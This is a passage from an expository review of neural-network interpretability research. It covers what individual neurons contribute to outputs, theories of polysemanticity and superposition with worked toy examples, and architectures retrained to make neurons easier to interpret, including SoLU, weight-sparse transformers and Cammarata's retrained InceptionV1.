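Shone and Dunlap apply this emphasis on outputs to neurons in general. In Part 1 of their study, they reconsider three reasons researchers moved away from neurons: one neuron fires on many unrelated inputs, representations seem to change from layer to layer, and a fact seems to involve many neurons. They look at what each neuron contributes to the model's output, then test these interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers.

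To interpret an output vector, they use the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Its matrix J captures a layer's average effect on the final layer. If w is a neuron's output vector, a its activation and U the unembedding, then leaving aside the final rescaling,

estimated effect on the logits = a × UJw

This includes the average effect that passes through later layers, which Geva and colleagues' ranking by Uw leaves out. That effect matters most for neurons early in the network.

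The "John" neuron fires on questions about password cracking and about who wrote a Gospel. Its inputs make it look polysemantic, but it promotes the same name in both cases. Because its activation is negative, it promotes the words at the bottom of the ranking for w. If a is −2, for example, the formula gives −2UJw.

In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less. This is substantial evidence against the view that a neuron's output usually mixes unrelated meanings. It is consistent with the earlier findings about inputs, since a neuron can fire in many unrelated settings and contribute the same concept in all of them. The figure depends on which concepts count as unrelated, and it covers only what a neuron contributes at one moment, not how often the same neuron serves different purposes in different contexts.

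Shone and Dunlap also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. This is plausible because a vector that an early layer adds to the residual stream stays there unless something removes it, so later layers can use it only if they respond to the same direction. The result makes it easier to compare neurons in different layers and to follow a concept through the network. It seems to conflict with the finding of Belrose and colleagues that decoding early layers works better with a separate correction for each layer. Both findings can be true if the whole stream shifts in ways that one neuron's contribution does not, and "most layers" also allows exceptions.

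Shone and Dunlap's results on facts partly support both sides of the dispute over knowledge neurons. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, far more than the handful that Dai and colleagues selected for each fact. But these neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, and the model recalled facts through several paths that Shone and Dunlap could interpret. The way a model recalls a fact can therefore be interpretable even if the fact isn't stored in one place. The results also fit Niu and colleagues' view that neurons hold something more general than facts. The "John" neuron, for example, contributes to two facts, so deleting it to remove one could weaken the other.

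The J-lens limits what this method can reveal. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some token positions contribute very noisy gradients to the lens's average. Their improved version groups similar activations, fits a separate matrix to each group and largely discards the groups that give poor readings. Even without this noise, the average can misdescribe a neuron in a context where later layers respond unusually. The lens is also poorly suited to entropy neurons and others whose effects no word in the vocabulary describes, because it expresses everything as words.

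Knowing what a neuron adds also doesn't tell a researcher when it will activate. Someone who knew only that the neuron promotes "John" could not predict that a question about password cracking would activate it. A full explanation still needs a description of the neuron's inputs, and the older objection about unrelated contexts applies to that description. In Part 2, Shone and Dunlap use both kinds of information to choose neurons for steering and for studying how models unlearn hazardous knowledge.

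## Theories of why one neuron answers to many things

A neuron that activates in unrelated contexts is hard to describe, even if its output is clear. Researchers have proposed several reasons why training might produce such neurons. The most influential is superposition, in which feature directions overlap because there are more features than dimensions. In a layer with more features than neurons, some neurons would then have to respond to several features. Other explanations apply even when there are enough dimensions for every feature.

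### A network with too few dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks to compress a list of numbers into a narrower layer and then rebuild it. Each number in the list x stands for a feature, such as whether a token refers to Martin Luther King. A feature is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. When S is high, the features are sparse, meaning that each one is rarely active. The network computes

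h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The vector h has fewer entries than x. Column i of W, written wᵢ, is the direction that represents feature i in the narrow layer, and multiplying by Wᵀ measures how far h points along each of these directions. Training minimises

L = Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

added up over all features and inputs, where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i.

In one experiment, the network had to fit five features of unequal importance into two dimensions. When the features were dense, it gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. At 80 percent sparsity it kept four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 percent it kept all five, spaced like the corners of a pentagon. Without the ReLU, sparsity made no difference, and the network never gained by representing more features than it had dimensions.

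The ReLU matters because it changes the cost of overlap. If only feature i is active, at full strength, its contribution to the loss is

Iᵢ(1 − ReLU(‖wᵢ‖² + bᵢ))² + Σ Iⱼ ReLU(wⱼ · wᵢ + bⱼ)²

where the sum runs over the other features. The first term shrinks when the network represents the feature well. The second is interference, the false signal that feature i produces for the others. Where two directions have a negative dot product, the ReLU turns the false signal into zero, so the overlap costs nothing. A negative bias can also cancel small positive overlaps, although it weakens the true signal too.

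Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) work out the smallest case in their survey of the theory, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. It has two features and one dimension, and each feature equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. If the network stores only one feature and always outputs 0 for the other, the average squared error is p. If it stores them as +1 and −1, it errs only when both are active and cancel out, so the error is 2p². Sharing the dimension therefore cuts the error from 0.1 to 0.02 when p = 0.1, but raises it from 0.6 to 0.72 when p = 0.6. Elhage and colleagues found that as a feature's sparsity and importance vary, trained networks switch abruptly between dropping it, letting it share a dimension and giving it a dimension of its own.

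### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose the narrow layer has two dimensions and must hold three features, A, B and C. The network gives them the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart, and the bias is zero. The dot product of any two directions is −0.5, so each active feature lowers the signals for the other two by 0.5.

| Active features | h | Signals for A, B, C | After the ReLU |
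|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| B | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| C | (−0.5, −0.87) | −0.5, −0.5, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active, the ReLU removes all the interference and the network recovers the input exactly. When two are active, the network outputs each at half strength. When all three are active, they cancel out, and no decoder could distinguish that input from one with no active features. If each feature is active 5 percent of the time, independently of the others, about 95 percent of the inputs with any active feature have just one, so the overlap seldom causes errors.

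If a researcher treats each axis of h as a neuron, the first neuron has a value of 1 for A and −0.5 for both B and C. The second has a value of 0 for A, 0.87 for B and −0.87 for C. If B is chess and C is Portuguese, the second neuron responds strongly to two unrelated subjects. Explaining each neuron's positive and negative poles separately would help, since three of the four poles respond to a single feature, but the negative pole of the first neuron still mixes B and C.

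Scherlis and colleagues (2022), whose results Shi and colleagues summarise, proposed a measure of how much of a dimension each feature gets:

Cᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖⁴ / Σⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)²

The sum includes the feature's product with itself, so A's share is 1 / (1 + 0.25 + 0.25), or two-thirds, and the three shares add up to the two dimensions available. In a related toy model, Scherlis and colleagues calculated the best way to divide dimensions among features. Very important features each get a whole dimension, unimportant ones get nothing, and those in between may share.

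Sharing helps in that model only if the features have a kurtosis above 3, where kurtosis is the average of f⁴ divided by the square of the average of f². A feature that is active with probability p, and equally likely to be +1 or −1 when active, has a kurtosis of 1/p, so sharing helps only if it is active less than a third of the time. A shortage of dimensions therefore leads to overlap in this model only if the features are also sparse.

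But these axes are not neurons in the usual sense. The network's output depends on W only through WᵀW, which contains the lengths of the directions and the angles between them. Rotating all three directions together therefore changes what each axis responds to but not the output. The ReLU acts on the rebuilt features, not on h. Applying it to h would turn C's vector, (−0.5, −0.87), into (0, 0) and erase the feature.

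The narrow layer is therefore a linear bottleneck without a privileged basis, much more like the residual stream than like a layer of MLP neurons. The experiment by Elhage and colleagues is good evidence that networks can pack features into a space like the residual stream, but extending the conclusion to MLP neurons requires a separate argument.

### Room for nearly orthogonal directions

A space with m dimensions has room for only m directions at exact right angles, but it has room for vastly more if small overlaps are acceptable. One way to construct them is to choose each of a direction's m entries at random to be +1/√m or −1/√m. The dot product of two such directions is then the average of m random signs. When m is large, this average is usually close to zero, and the probability that it is further than ε from zero is at most 2e^(−mε²/2).

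With N directions there are about N²/2 pairs, so the expected number of pairs that overlap by more than ε is less than N²e^(−mε²/2). If N is below e^(mε²/4), that expected number is below 1, so some set of N directions has no such pair. The exponent is proportional to m, so doubling the number of dimensions squares the guaranteed number of directions. For ε = 0.1, that number is about 28,000 in 4,096 dimensions and about 780 million in 8,192.

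Still, a network can't use all these directions at once, because the overlaps add up. With 20 active features and overlaps of 0.1, the interference on another feature could reach 2, twice the value of a fully active feature. According to Shi and colleagues, a single linear readout that works for every combination of k active features needs a width that grows almost as fast as k². A decoder that searches for the fewest features that explain the activations needs a width roughly proportional to k, but one matrix multiplication and a ReLU can't do this search.

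### Storing features and computing with them

Preserving a feature is easier than computing something new from it. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni et al., 2024) studies a layer that must detect when two properties, such as "French" and "legal", are both present, for every pair in a long list of properties. With one neuron per pair, 1,000 properties would need 499,500 neurons.

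Their alternative connects each neuron to a random subset of the properties and gives it a bias of −1. Suppose one neuron's subset is French text, legal language, questions and plural nouns. Its activation is the number of these that are present, minus 1, or zero if none are. It activates on a French contract and on a question with a plural noun. A later layer detects French legal text by averaging all the neurons whose subsets contain both properties. All of them activate on such a text, and only a few activate when some other pair is present. Each neuron helps to detect several unrelated pairs, so it is polysemantic by construction.

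The layer needs only about m^(2/3) neurons for m properties, ignoring logarithmic factors. But Shi and colleagues calculate that in one version of the result, the logarithmic factor is about 25 billion for a million properties. The construction proves that neurons can share work in this way, though it gives little indication of how many neurons a real model saves.

A layer can compute far fewer features than it can represent. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) shows that, for sparse on-off features, the number a layer of width m can represent grows exponentially with m. The number of new features it can compute grows no faster than about m²/log m, if the network has a fixed depth, stores a fixed number of bits per weight and must be able to compute any arrangement of outputs within a given family. This limit arises because the weights have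 to specify which outputs to compute, and a layer has only about m² weights. A specialised network that computes one particular set of outputs might need fewer.

Neither result implies that training produces such solutions. In a small experiment, Elhage and colleagues trained a network to compute the absolute values of sparse numbers. Each absolute value normally takes two ReLU neurons, one for positive inputs and one for negative, but the trained network shared its neurons among several features. When one neuron wrongly raised an unrelated output, another pushed that output below zero, and the final ReLU set it to zero.

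Braun and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 neurons that seemed to apply a ReLU to each of 100 inputs. Bhagat and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, found that the network's target also included an unintended linear mixture of the inputs. When they removed the mixture, the network no longer outperformed one that handles only 50 inputs.

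Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) then trained on the target without the mixture. With squared error, the network handled half the inputs and ignored the rest. When they raised the errors to the fourth power instead, which penalises a few large errors much more than many small ones, the network handled all 100. Each input used 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 inputs. Training can therefore produce computation in superposition, but whether it does can depend on the loss. Language models use a different loss from either of these, so neither result applies directly to them.

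### Other ways to get polysemantic neurons

Features can mix across neurons even when a layer has enough neurons to give each feature its own. For example, a layer of two neurons might represent two features at right angles, with directions (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Both neurons respond to both features, but a 45-degree rotation separates the features completely. The nonlinearity somewhat favors aligning features with neurons, but other pressures in training may be stronger.

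Sometimes the computation itself calls for a mixture. A network can multiply two quantities with the identity

xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²) / 4

which it can carry out with neurons that respond to x + y and others that respond to x − y. A researcher looking for neurons that track x or y alone would call all of these polysemantic, although there are only two quantities to represent. The arithmetic neurons that Feucht and colleagues found pose a similar problem, since a neuron that responds to 4, 14 and 24 looks arbitrary until someone recognises a circle with period 10.

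Superposition also assumes that features combine by addition and that a stronger feature is a longer vector in the same direction. In a nonlinear code, a neuron could instead mean one thing at an activation of 1 and something unrelated at an activation of 3. Hewitt's specially optimised steering vector triggered a different task at each of four strengths, which is evidence that a language model can respond to a direction in this way.

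Random initialisation can also cause one neuron to respond to several features. Lecomte and colleagues (2024) studied small networks with at least as many neurons as features, so each feature could have had its own neuron. The random starting weights sometimes left two features closest to the same neuron, and a training penalty or noise that favoured sparse activations then kept them there. The researchers call this incidental polysemanticity. If 100 features each settled on one of 1,000 neurons at random, about five pairs would share a neuron, even though at least 900 neurons would be unused.

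These causes need different remedies. A suitable rotation would undo the first kind of mixing, and a different initialisation or training penalty might prevent the accidental kind. Superposition is harder to reverse because no rotation can separate more features than there are dimensions, so researchers turned to sparse autoencoders. Reading a neuron's top passages doesn't reveal which cause is responsible, and Shi and colleagues point out that nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained model. Cammarata rejects superposition as the explanation for the best-known polysemantic neurons in image models. He attributes most apparent mixing to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron extends one function to related cases.

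### Superposition in the residual stream but not in neurons

Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, accepts that something like superposition occurs in the residual stream but doesn't expect it among MLP neurons. Her claim is limited to well-trained models at or near full capacity, because a model with spare capacity doesn't need to compress anything. She argues that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, that the residual stream needs compression much more than the neurons do, and that correcting the resulting errors would probably not be worthwhile. She also cites a decomposition of a trained model that found fewer active components in the MLP layers than there are neurons.

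The mathematics behind the first point comes from Linsefors and Bushnaq (2025), in *Circuits in Superposition 2*. They embed many small circuits, each d neurons wide, in a network whose layers have D neurons, with at most z circuits active at a time. In the first layer, active circuits leak some signal into inactive ones that share their neurons. From the second layer on, the leaked signal returns to the active circuits as noise. Because it can return through a large number of inactive circuits, this becomes the largest source of error. Keeping it below the signal for every input limits the number of circuits to about

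D² / (z²d²)

leaving aside logarithmic factors. If each circuit had its own neurons instead, D/d circuits would fit. Superposition therefore increases the number of circuits only if z is below √(D/d). For layers of 10,000 neurons and circuits 10 neurons wide, the figures are as follows.

| Circuits active at once | Circuits that fit with shared neurons | Circuits that fit with separate neurons |
|---|---|---|
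| 10 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 32 | about 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 100 | 1,000 |

The objection about noise is stronger the more circuits a typical token uses. That number, z, is difficult to measure in a language model because a researcher would first have to know what the circuits are. In the first row, sharing neurons allows ten times as many circuits, so the calculation suggests a limit on superposition among neurons but doesn't rule it out.

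Linsefors's argument is stronger on where compression is needed. Each layer of Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 neurons, while the residual stream has 4,096 dimensions and receives the output of all 32 layers. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained a sparse autoencoder with about 34 million features on the residual stream of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. About 65 percent of the features never activated on a sample of ten million tokens, leaving about 12 million that did, and fewer than 300 were active on an average token. The number of features depends partly on the size chosen for the autoencoder, so it isn't a count of the features Claude uses. But the results fit the conditions for superposition well, with a very large set of useful directions and few of them active at once.

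Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, agree with Linsefors about the residual stream. They describe how passing many features through it connects unrelated features. They also assume that neurons are polysemantic, so researchers who share her view of the stream may still reject her view of neurons. A layer of 14,336 neurons is under less pressure than the stream to fit many features into limited space, but it could still have more than 14,336 useful things to compute.

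Whether error correction is worthwhile depends on the circuit's width, n, and the number of features active at once, k. Hänni and colleagues alternate layers that compute with layers that correct errors. This doubles the depth but lets a circuit n neurons wide fit into a network about n^(2/3)k² wide, ignoring logarithmic factors. A circuit a million neurons wide would need a network about 10,000k² wide. That is 40,000 neurons per layer if k is 2, a large saving even at twice the depth, but a million if k is 10, which saves nothing. Linsefors's judgement is therefore plausible for layers that handle many features at once, though the calculation covers only one design.

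The count of components is more direct evidence because it comes from a trained language model. The method, which Goodfire calls adversarial parameter decomposition or VPD, splits a model's weights into components that each perform a small part of its computation. It searches for a decomposition in which only a small fraction of the components are needed for any given input. If MLP layers used superposition heavily, we would expect more active components than neurons, but Linsefors reports fewer.

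However, the count may be too low if the method merges circuits that are hard to separate or misses rare ones. Even if there are fewer components than neurons, each component may not correspond to a single neuron. The components could lie at an angle to the neuron axes, as in the rotation example, which would make the neurons polysemantic even with enough neurons for each component to have its own. Linsefors could therefore be right about superposition even if most neurons were hard to interpret.

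Shone and Dunlap's finding that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once also supports her. If two unrelated circuits share a neuron, its one output vector has to serve both, so whenever one circuit is active, the neuron also adds some of the other's output as interference. But in the design by Hänni and colleagues, a neuron may serve dozens of pairs. Its output vector would then blend many weak contributions, and a list of the words it promotes might look like noise instead of two clear concepts.

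### More facts than neurons

Language models store far more facts than they have neurons, which seems to require superposition. Linsefors maintains that it does not. She can be right only if a fact does not need its own neuron or direction.

A model clearly doesn't need a separate neuron for each fact when the facts follow a rule. The 28 neurons that Feucht and colleagues identified handle thousands of different sums because they represent positions on a few circles. Facts may also share parts, as with the "John" neuron, so a model might recall many facts by combining a smaller number of meaningful neurons.

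Arbitrary facts, such as dates of birth, are harder to explain this way, but the number a model can store is limited by its weights rather than its neurons. Suppose a model must store a million facts, each with one of a million possible answers. Each answer takes about 20 bits to specify, so the facts take about 20 million bits. A gated neuron in Llama-3.1-8B has 12,288 weights, 4,096 for each of its three vectors. Even at one bit per weight, about 1,600 neurons have enough weights to store the million facts.

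In *MLPs are Hebbian Memories*, Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026) build such a layer by writing facts into an MLP with a formula instead of training. A transformer block can then use the layer to recall the facts. The number of parameters needed to store F facts grows in proportion to F log F, the best rate that information theory allows. Earlier measurements suggest that trained language models come close to this rate.

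In a Hebbian memory, the weights are the sum of the associations between each stored input and its output, so each fact is spread over many neurons and each neuron helps store many facts. Whether this is superposition depends on what counts as a feature. If each fact is a feature, the layer holds more features than it has neurons, and the objection to Linsefors stands. If the features are the subjects and answers, and facts are only links between them, then storing a million links needs no extra directions among the neurons. On either definition, a researcher who reads the layer's neurons one at a time might find no clear meaning in any of them.

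### Compound words as a counterexample

The best evidence against Linsefors comes from the compound-word neurons that Gurnee and colleagues studied in trained language models. Three of these neurons, for example, picked out "social security" only in combination, as neurons should if they compute more features than there are neurons. Linsefors restricts her claim to models near full capacity, but the smallest model studied, with 70 million parameters, is unlikely to have had capacity to spare, so her claim should cover it.

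Her argument about noise may still explain why the weights of those models pointed to much more superposition in the first quarter of the layers than in the rest. In Linsefors and Bushnaq's calculation, the most damaging noise appears only from the second layer of shared computation onward. Layers close to the input can combine clean information about individual tokens, while later layers receive the errors of earlier ones.

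The evidence would therefore better fit a narrower version of her claim, that superposition is common among neurons in early layers and rare among those in later ones. Nobody has established whether this pattern holds in large gated models. Researchers could test it by searching the later layers of such a model for features that only a combination of polysemantic neurons can detect, then ablating the combination to check whether the model uses it.

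## Retraining networks to make neurons clearer

Most studies of neurons examine a network after training. Researchers can also change the architecture or training procedure, retrain the network, and check whether its neurons become easier to explain. The effect on performance can help explain why neurons respond to several things. If the network has too few neurons to represent each thing separately, making each neuron more specialized should hurt performance. A better design might make neurons clearer without hurting performance if the cause is a poor design.

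### Softmax linear units

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, changed the nonlinearity in the MLP layer. The usual functions act on each neuron separately, but their softmax linear unit, or SoLU, makes the neurons in a layer compete:

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

Softmax turns the layer's values into positive shares that add up to 1, with much larger shares for larger values. SoLU then multiplies each value by its share. The values (4, 1, 4, 1) become roughly (2, 0, 2, 0), so strong neurons suppress weak ones. The values (4, 0, 0, 0) hardly change, while (1, 1, 1, 1) shrink to a quarter of their size. A feature spread over many neurons therefore comes out weaker than a feature on one neuron, so training favors aligning features with neurons.

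On its own, SoLU reduced performance to that of a standard model 30 to 50 percent smaller. Elhage and colleagues recovered the loss by adding a normalisation step after it, which subtracts the layer's average value and divides by the standard deviation. They trained models with 1 to 64 layers and up to about 50 billion parameters. With the extra step, each performed like a standard model within 5 percent of its size.

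Three of the researchers then rated 60 neurons from each model without knowing which design it used. They spent one or two minutes reading the passages that activated each neuron most, and marked the neuron interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80 percent of its strongest activations. In models with up to 40 layers, the new design raised the share of interpretable neurons from about 35 percent to about 60 percent. With 64 layers, the share rose only from 33 to 42 percent, a difference of about five neurons in 60, which could easily be chance. Elhage and colleagues suggest that neurons in the largest model may represent concepts too sophisticated to recognise in two minutes.

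The extra normalisation makes the improvement harder to interpret, because it can restore a feature that SoLU has weakened. The table compares a feature on one neuron with a feature spread over four neurons.

| Input | After SoLU | After normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | (3.79, 0, 0, 0) | (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58) |
| (1, −1, 1, −1) | (0.44, −0.06, 0.44, −0.06) | (1, −1, 1, −1) |

After SoLU, the largest value in the first row is more than eight times the largest in the second. Normalisation reduces this ratio to less than two and restores the spread-out pattern to its original strength. The raters saw the activations before normalisation, where such a pattern is easy to miss.

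One of the researchers looked for this effect in a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right", especially when they described body parts. He sorted about a thousand examples by whether they fitted that pattern. Among weak activations, unrelated examples were much more common after normalisation than before it. He did not sort the examples blind, so the result is only suggestive, but we would expect it if the network were passing other features through in small activations.

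Elhage and colleagues regard the drop in performance and its recovery as circumstantial evidence for superposition. However, they originally added the normalisation to control the scale of the activations and make training easier, so part of the recovery may be unrelated to features sharing neurons. They later became more pessimistic about their rating method because it ignores weak activations, a problem that is worse in a network designed to make strong activations clear.

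The SoLU models let the team understand neurons in early layers, where it had made almost no progress before. One neuron responded to the word "die" in German, another in Dutch and a third in Afrikaans, and none of the three responded to it in English. Some neurons also seemed to split as models grew. For example, a neuron for hexadecimal numbers in a small model corresponded to separate neurons for particular hexadecimal characters in a larger one.

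### Transformers with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues limited the connections between neurons in small transformers trained on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest entries in every weight matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron could therefore exchange information with only a few coordinates of the residual stream, which discouraged the network from spreading a concept over more neurons than it needed.

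The team wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, they used pruning to search for the smallest set of parts that could still do it, with all other parts held at their average activations over the training text. The parts were neurons, single channels of attention heads, and the points where a layer reads or writes one coordinate of the residual stream. The team measured the size of the resulting circuit by counting its connections, which are the nonzero weights between the remaining parts.

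One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 parts and 9 connections, and works as follows:

1. Two neurons in the first MLP layer respond to the opening quotation mark. They produce one signal that is positive for either kind of mark, and another that is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. At the end of the string, an attention head in a later layer uses the first signal to find the opening mark.
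3. The head copies the second signal to the end of the string. A positive value promotes a double mark and a negative value promotes a single one.

Keeping only such a circuit preserved performance on its task, and removing it from the full model severely damaged performance. But the quotation circuit uses only 9 of the 41 connections that its two neurons and two attention channels have. The other 32 presumably serve other behaviours. Gao and colleagues found that some parts had a single meaning across the training text while others did not.

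Their study of a second circuit is a better test of understanding. This circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. An attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text, and a high average indicates a list inside another list. Two opening brackets give an average of 0.2 among 10 tokens, but 0.04 among 50. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists, and it did, even without pruning. They also made the model close a simple list with two brackets by putting an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment.

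An explanation that predicts new mistakes is much more convincing than a label that fits known examples. But this explanation mostly concerns attention channels and leaves out 48 MLP neurons in a later layer. The team also chose the three circuits it studied closely because they looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day.

Circuits in ordinary, dense models that predicted text equally well had about 16 times as many connections. Part of this gap probably comes from how the team counted. The procedure removes parts but not individual connections, so in a dense model every tiny weight between two remaining parts counts. Ten neurons that read from ten coordinates have 100 connections in a dense model, even if only a few of them matter. The comparison is therefore good evidence that sparse models have simpler wiring, but weaker evidence that a dense model's neurons have more meanings.

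Sparser weights gave smaller circuits but worse predictions when the total number of parameters stayed the same. Larger models with the same number of nonzero weights had both smaller circuits and better predictions. However, sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, and the team had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Even the small models spread some concepts over several neurons in the more complex tasks, which may mean that a little superposition is useful.

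To study dense models, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to use a single mark. A second experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. The team acknowledges that the bridges resemble sparse autoencoders, so this method again relies on a second model that only approximates the one being studied.

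### Clear signals without clear meanings

A design can also build a kind of logic into each neuron. Oskin (2026), in *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, used an MLP layer that computes pairs of values, A and B, each between 0 and 1. The layer combines them as A × B, which is high when both are high, and A × (1 − B), which is high when A is high and B is low. To make the values easy to read, Oskin penalised any value v that was not close to 0 or 1, using the average of v(1 − v) as the penalty.

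Too strong a penalty made units useless. If μ is a unit's average value, then

average of v(1 − v) = μ(1 − μ) − variance

A unit that is on for half of all inputs and off for the rest has an average of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25, so its penalty is zero. A dead unit, which is always off, also has a penalty of zero, and it is easier to learn than a useful detector. Oskin solved this by also penalising units whose values varied too little.

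The resulting model performed as well as a conventional one, and 78 percent of its MLP layers' A and B values were close to 0 or 1 and varied with the context. But training rewarded both of these properties, and a value can switch cleanly between 0 and 1 without responding to anything a person could name. When Oskin translated what the units add to the residual stream into words, only about half gave a recognisable category. Abstract concepts were also spread over many units, especially in deeper layers.

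### The circuit behind superposition

Cammarata's October 2026 essay, which he calls a working hypothesis, offers a different account of why neurons looked tangled. Much of the essay concerns InceptionV1, a 2014 image classifier on which researchers developed many of their methods. In 2019, he and Chris Olah found a circuit in it that became the standard illustration of superposition. They published it with colleagues the following year in *Zoom In*. A neuron for cars seemed to pass its signal to a group of neurons for dogs. The team concluded that the network was storing the car feature in a combination of unrelated neurons, from which later neurons could recover it.

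Cammarata now argues that no later neuron recovers the car feature from that combination. If he is right, the circuit lacks something superposition requires, because storing a feature this way is useful only if the network can retrieve it. He also says it was the only such circuit he ever saw and that, to his knowledge, nobody has published another like it.

Leiphone's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a Chinese news account of Cammarata's essay, reports his new interpretation that the "dog" neurons respond to objects that face the camera and look symmetrical, including many dogs and the fronts of cars. His team reached this view by tracing gradients through the circuit and ablating parts of it. The original interpretation relied on images that an algorithm had generated to activate each neuron as strongly as possible. Because the training set contained many more dogs than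 cars, the algorithm kept producing dogs.

Cammarata's team also re-examined the neuron that responds to cat faces and car fronts, and concluded that it detects V shapes. A fox's pointed face and a V-shaped jet of water activate its positive pole, while balls, round faces and wheels activate its negative pole. If so, a car seen from the front should activate the neuron more than the same car seen from the side with its wheels visible. Such comparisons matter because "V shape" is so loose a description that a determined observer could find one in many pictures. Varying the shape while keeping the object the same would test the conclusion more strictly than collecting more examples.

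Even if both new interpretations are correct, they rule out only two examples of superposition, and it could still occur elsewhere. They do weaken the historical case for superposition in image models, which relied heavily on these examples.

### InceptionV1 with a modern design

Researchers had found almost no easily interpretable neurons in InceptionV1's last layer. Cammarata blames faults in the architecture, which he says overloaded the later layers, and weak tools that made the problem look worse. He retrained the network with architectural improvements that other researchers had since developed to help deep layers learn. He kept the model size and training data the same, and reports that 99 to 100 percent of the last layer's neurons became easily interpretable.

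This is a much larger improvement than SoLU achieved, but both the architecture and the tools used to interpret it had changed. Leiphone reports that his newer tools also made the original network considerably more readable, so they explain part of the rise from almost none. The architecture must explain some of it too, since the original design still produced messy deep layers when he retrained it. To separate the two effects, someone would have to rate both networks with both sets of tools.

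The share of neurons judged interpretable also depends on the rater. The SoLU raters followed a fixed rule and did not know which network a neuron came from, yet one judged about 20 percent of the standard models' neurons interpretable and the other two about 40 percent. The first rater seemed less willing to ignore weak activations. The 99 percent figure could fall under a stricter rule, since it comes from a team that has spent months with the network and has a theory about it. Cammarata has published the retrained network for anyone to browse, so outside raters could check his figure without knowing his labels.

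He also trained versions of the network across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly readable at every size. In smaller networks, one neuron might respond to many kinds of car, while larger networks had separate neurons for specific cars. This resembles the splitting of the hexadecimal neuron in the SoLU models. Real features often share a broader category, unlike those in the simplest toy models of superposition, so a small network can use fewer neurons by making fewer distinctions.

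In the most extreme test that Leiphone describes, the team cut one of InceptionV1's layers from 480 neurons to 10 and trained the network from scratch. The layer has no residual stream around it, so all the information had to pass through those 10 neurons. Each one remained interpretable; for example, a single neuron for curves and rings replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles.

The result is striking, but this layer is a favourable place to look for it. Rare features are more likely to be in superposition, and curves appear in nearly every picture, although a curve at one particular angle and position is less common. The squeezed network's accuracy also matters, because a network that loses most of its ability may have discarded the features it would otherwise have had to pack together. A stronger test would squeeze a later layer, where features such as dog breeds are rarer,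 and measure how many of them the network could still recognise.

### Growth into neighbouring meanings

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what he calls recursive generalization. A neuron starts with one function during training and extends it to related cases, which can lead to further cases. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last would think the neuron had two unrelated meanings. When Cammarata retrained the original InceptionV1 and followed the least readable neurons he could find, they too were extending to related cases.

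With enough reasonable steps, a chain of associations could probably link flowers to any other object. Leiphone's example goes from rapeseed flowers through yellow objects, round objects and dogs in flower fields to broccoli. The theory therefore needs predictions that would fail if the packing were arbitrary.

If a neuron's response to "do it yourself" grew out of its response to "diy", it should respond to "diy" earlier in training. Under arbitrary packing, a neuron could acquire two unrelated meanings without any intermediate meaning linking them. Researchers can check the order by saving copies of a network throughout training and running the same inputs through each copy. They would need to write down the expected chain before looking at the results, because otherwise they could choose whichever chain fitted.

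Another test is to train the same network several times from different random starting weights. Suppose each run packs 1,000 concepts into neurons at random, two to a neuron. Any pair chosen in advance, such as "diy" and "do it yourself", would share a neuron in about one run in 1,000, and the chance of this happening at least twice in ten runs is below 0.005 percent. If related concepts repeatedly share a neuron, random packing is a poor explanation.

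Either superposition or growth could make some pairs of concepts recur more often than chance would, so the kind of pair matters too. Superposition should more often pair concepts that seldom appear in the same input, because these interfere least, while growth should more often pair concepts that resemble each other or appear together. A wholly random pattern would not prove superposition either, since Lecomte and colleagues found that random starting weights can have the same effect.

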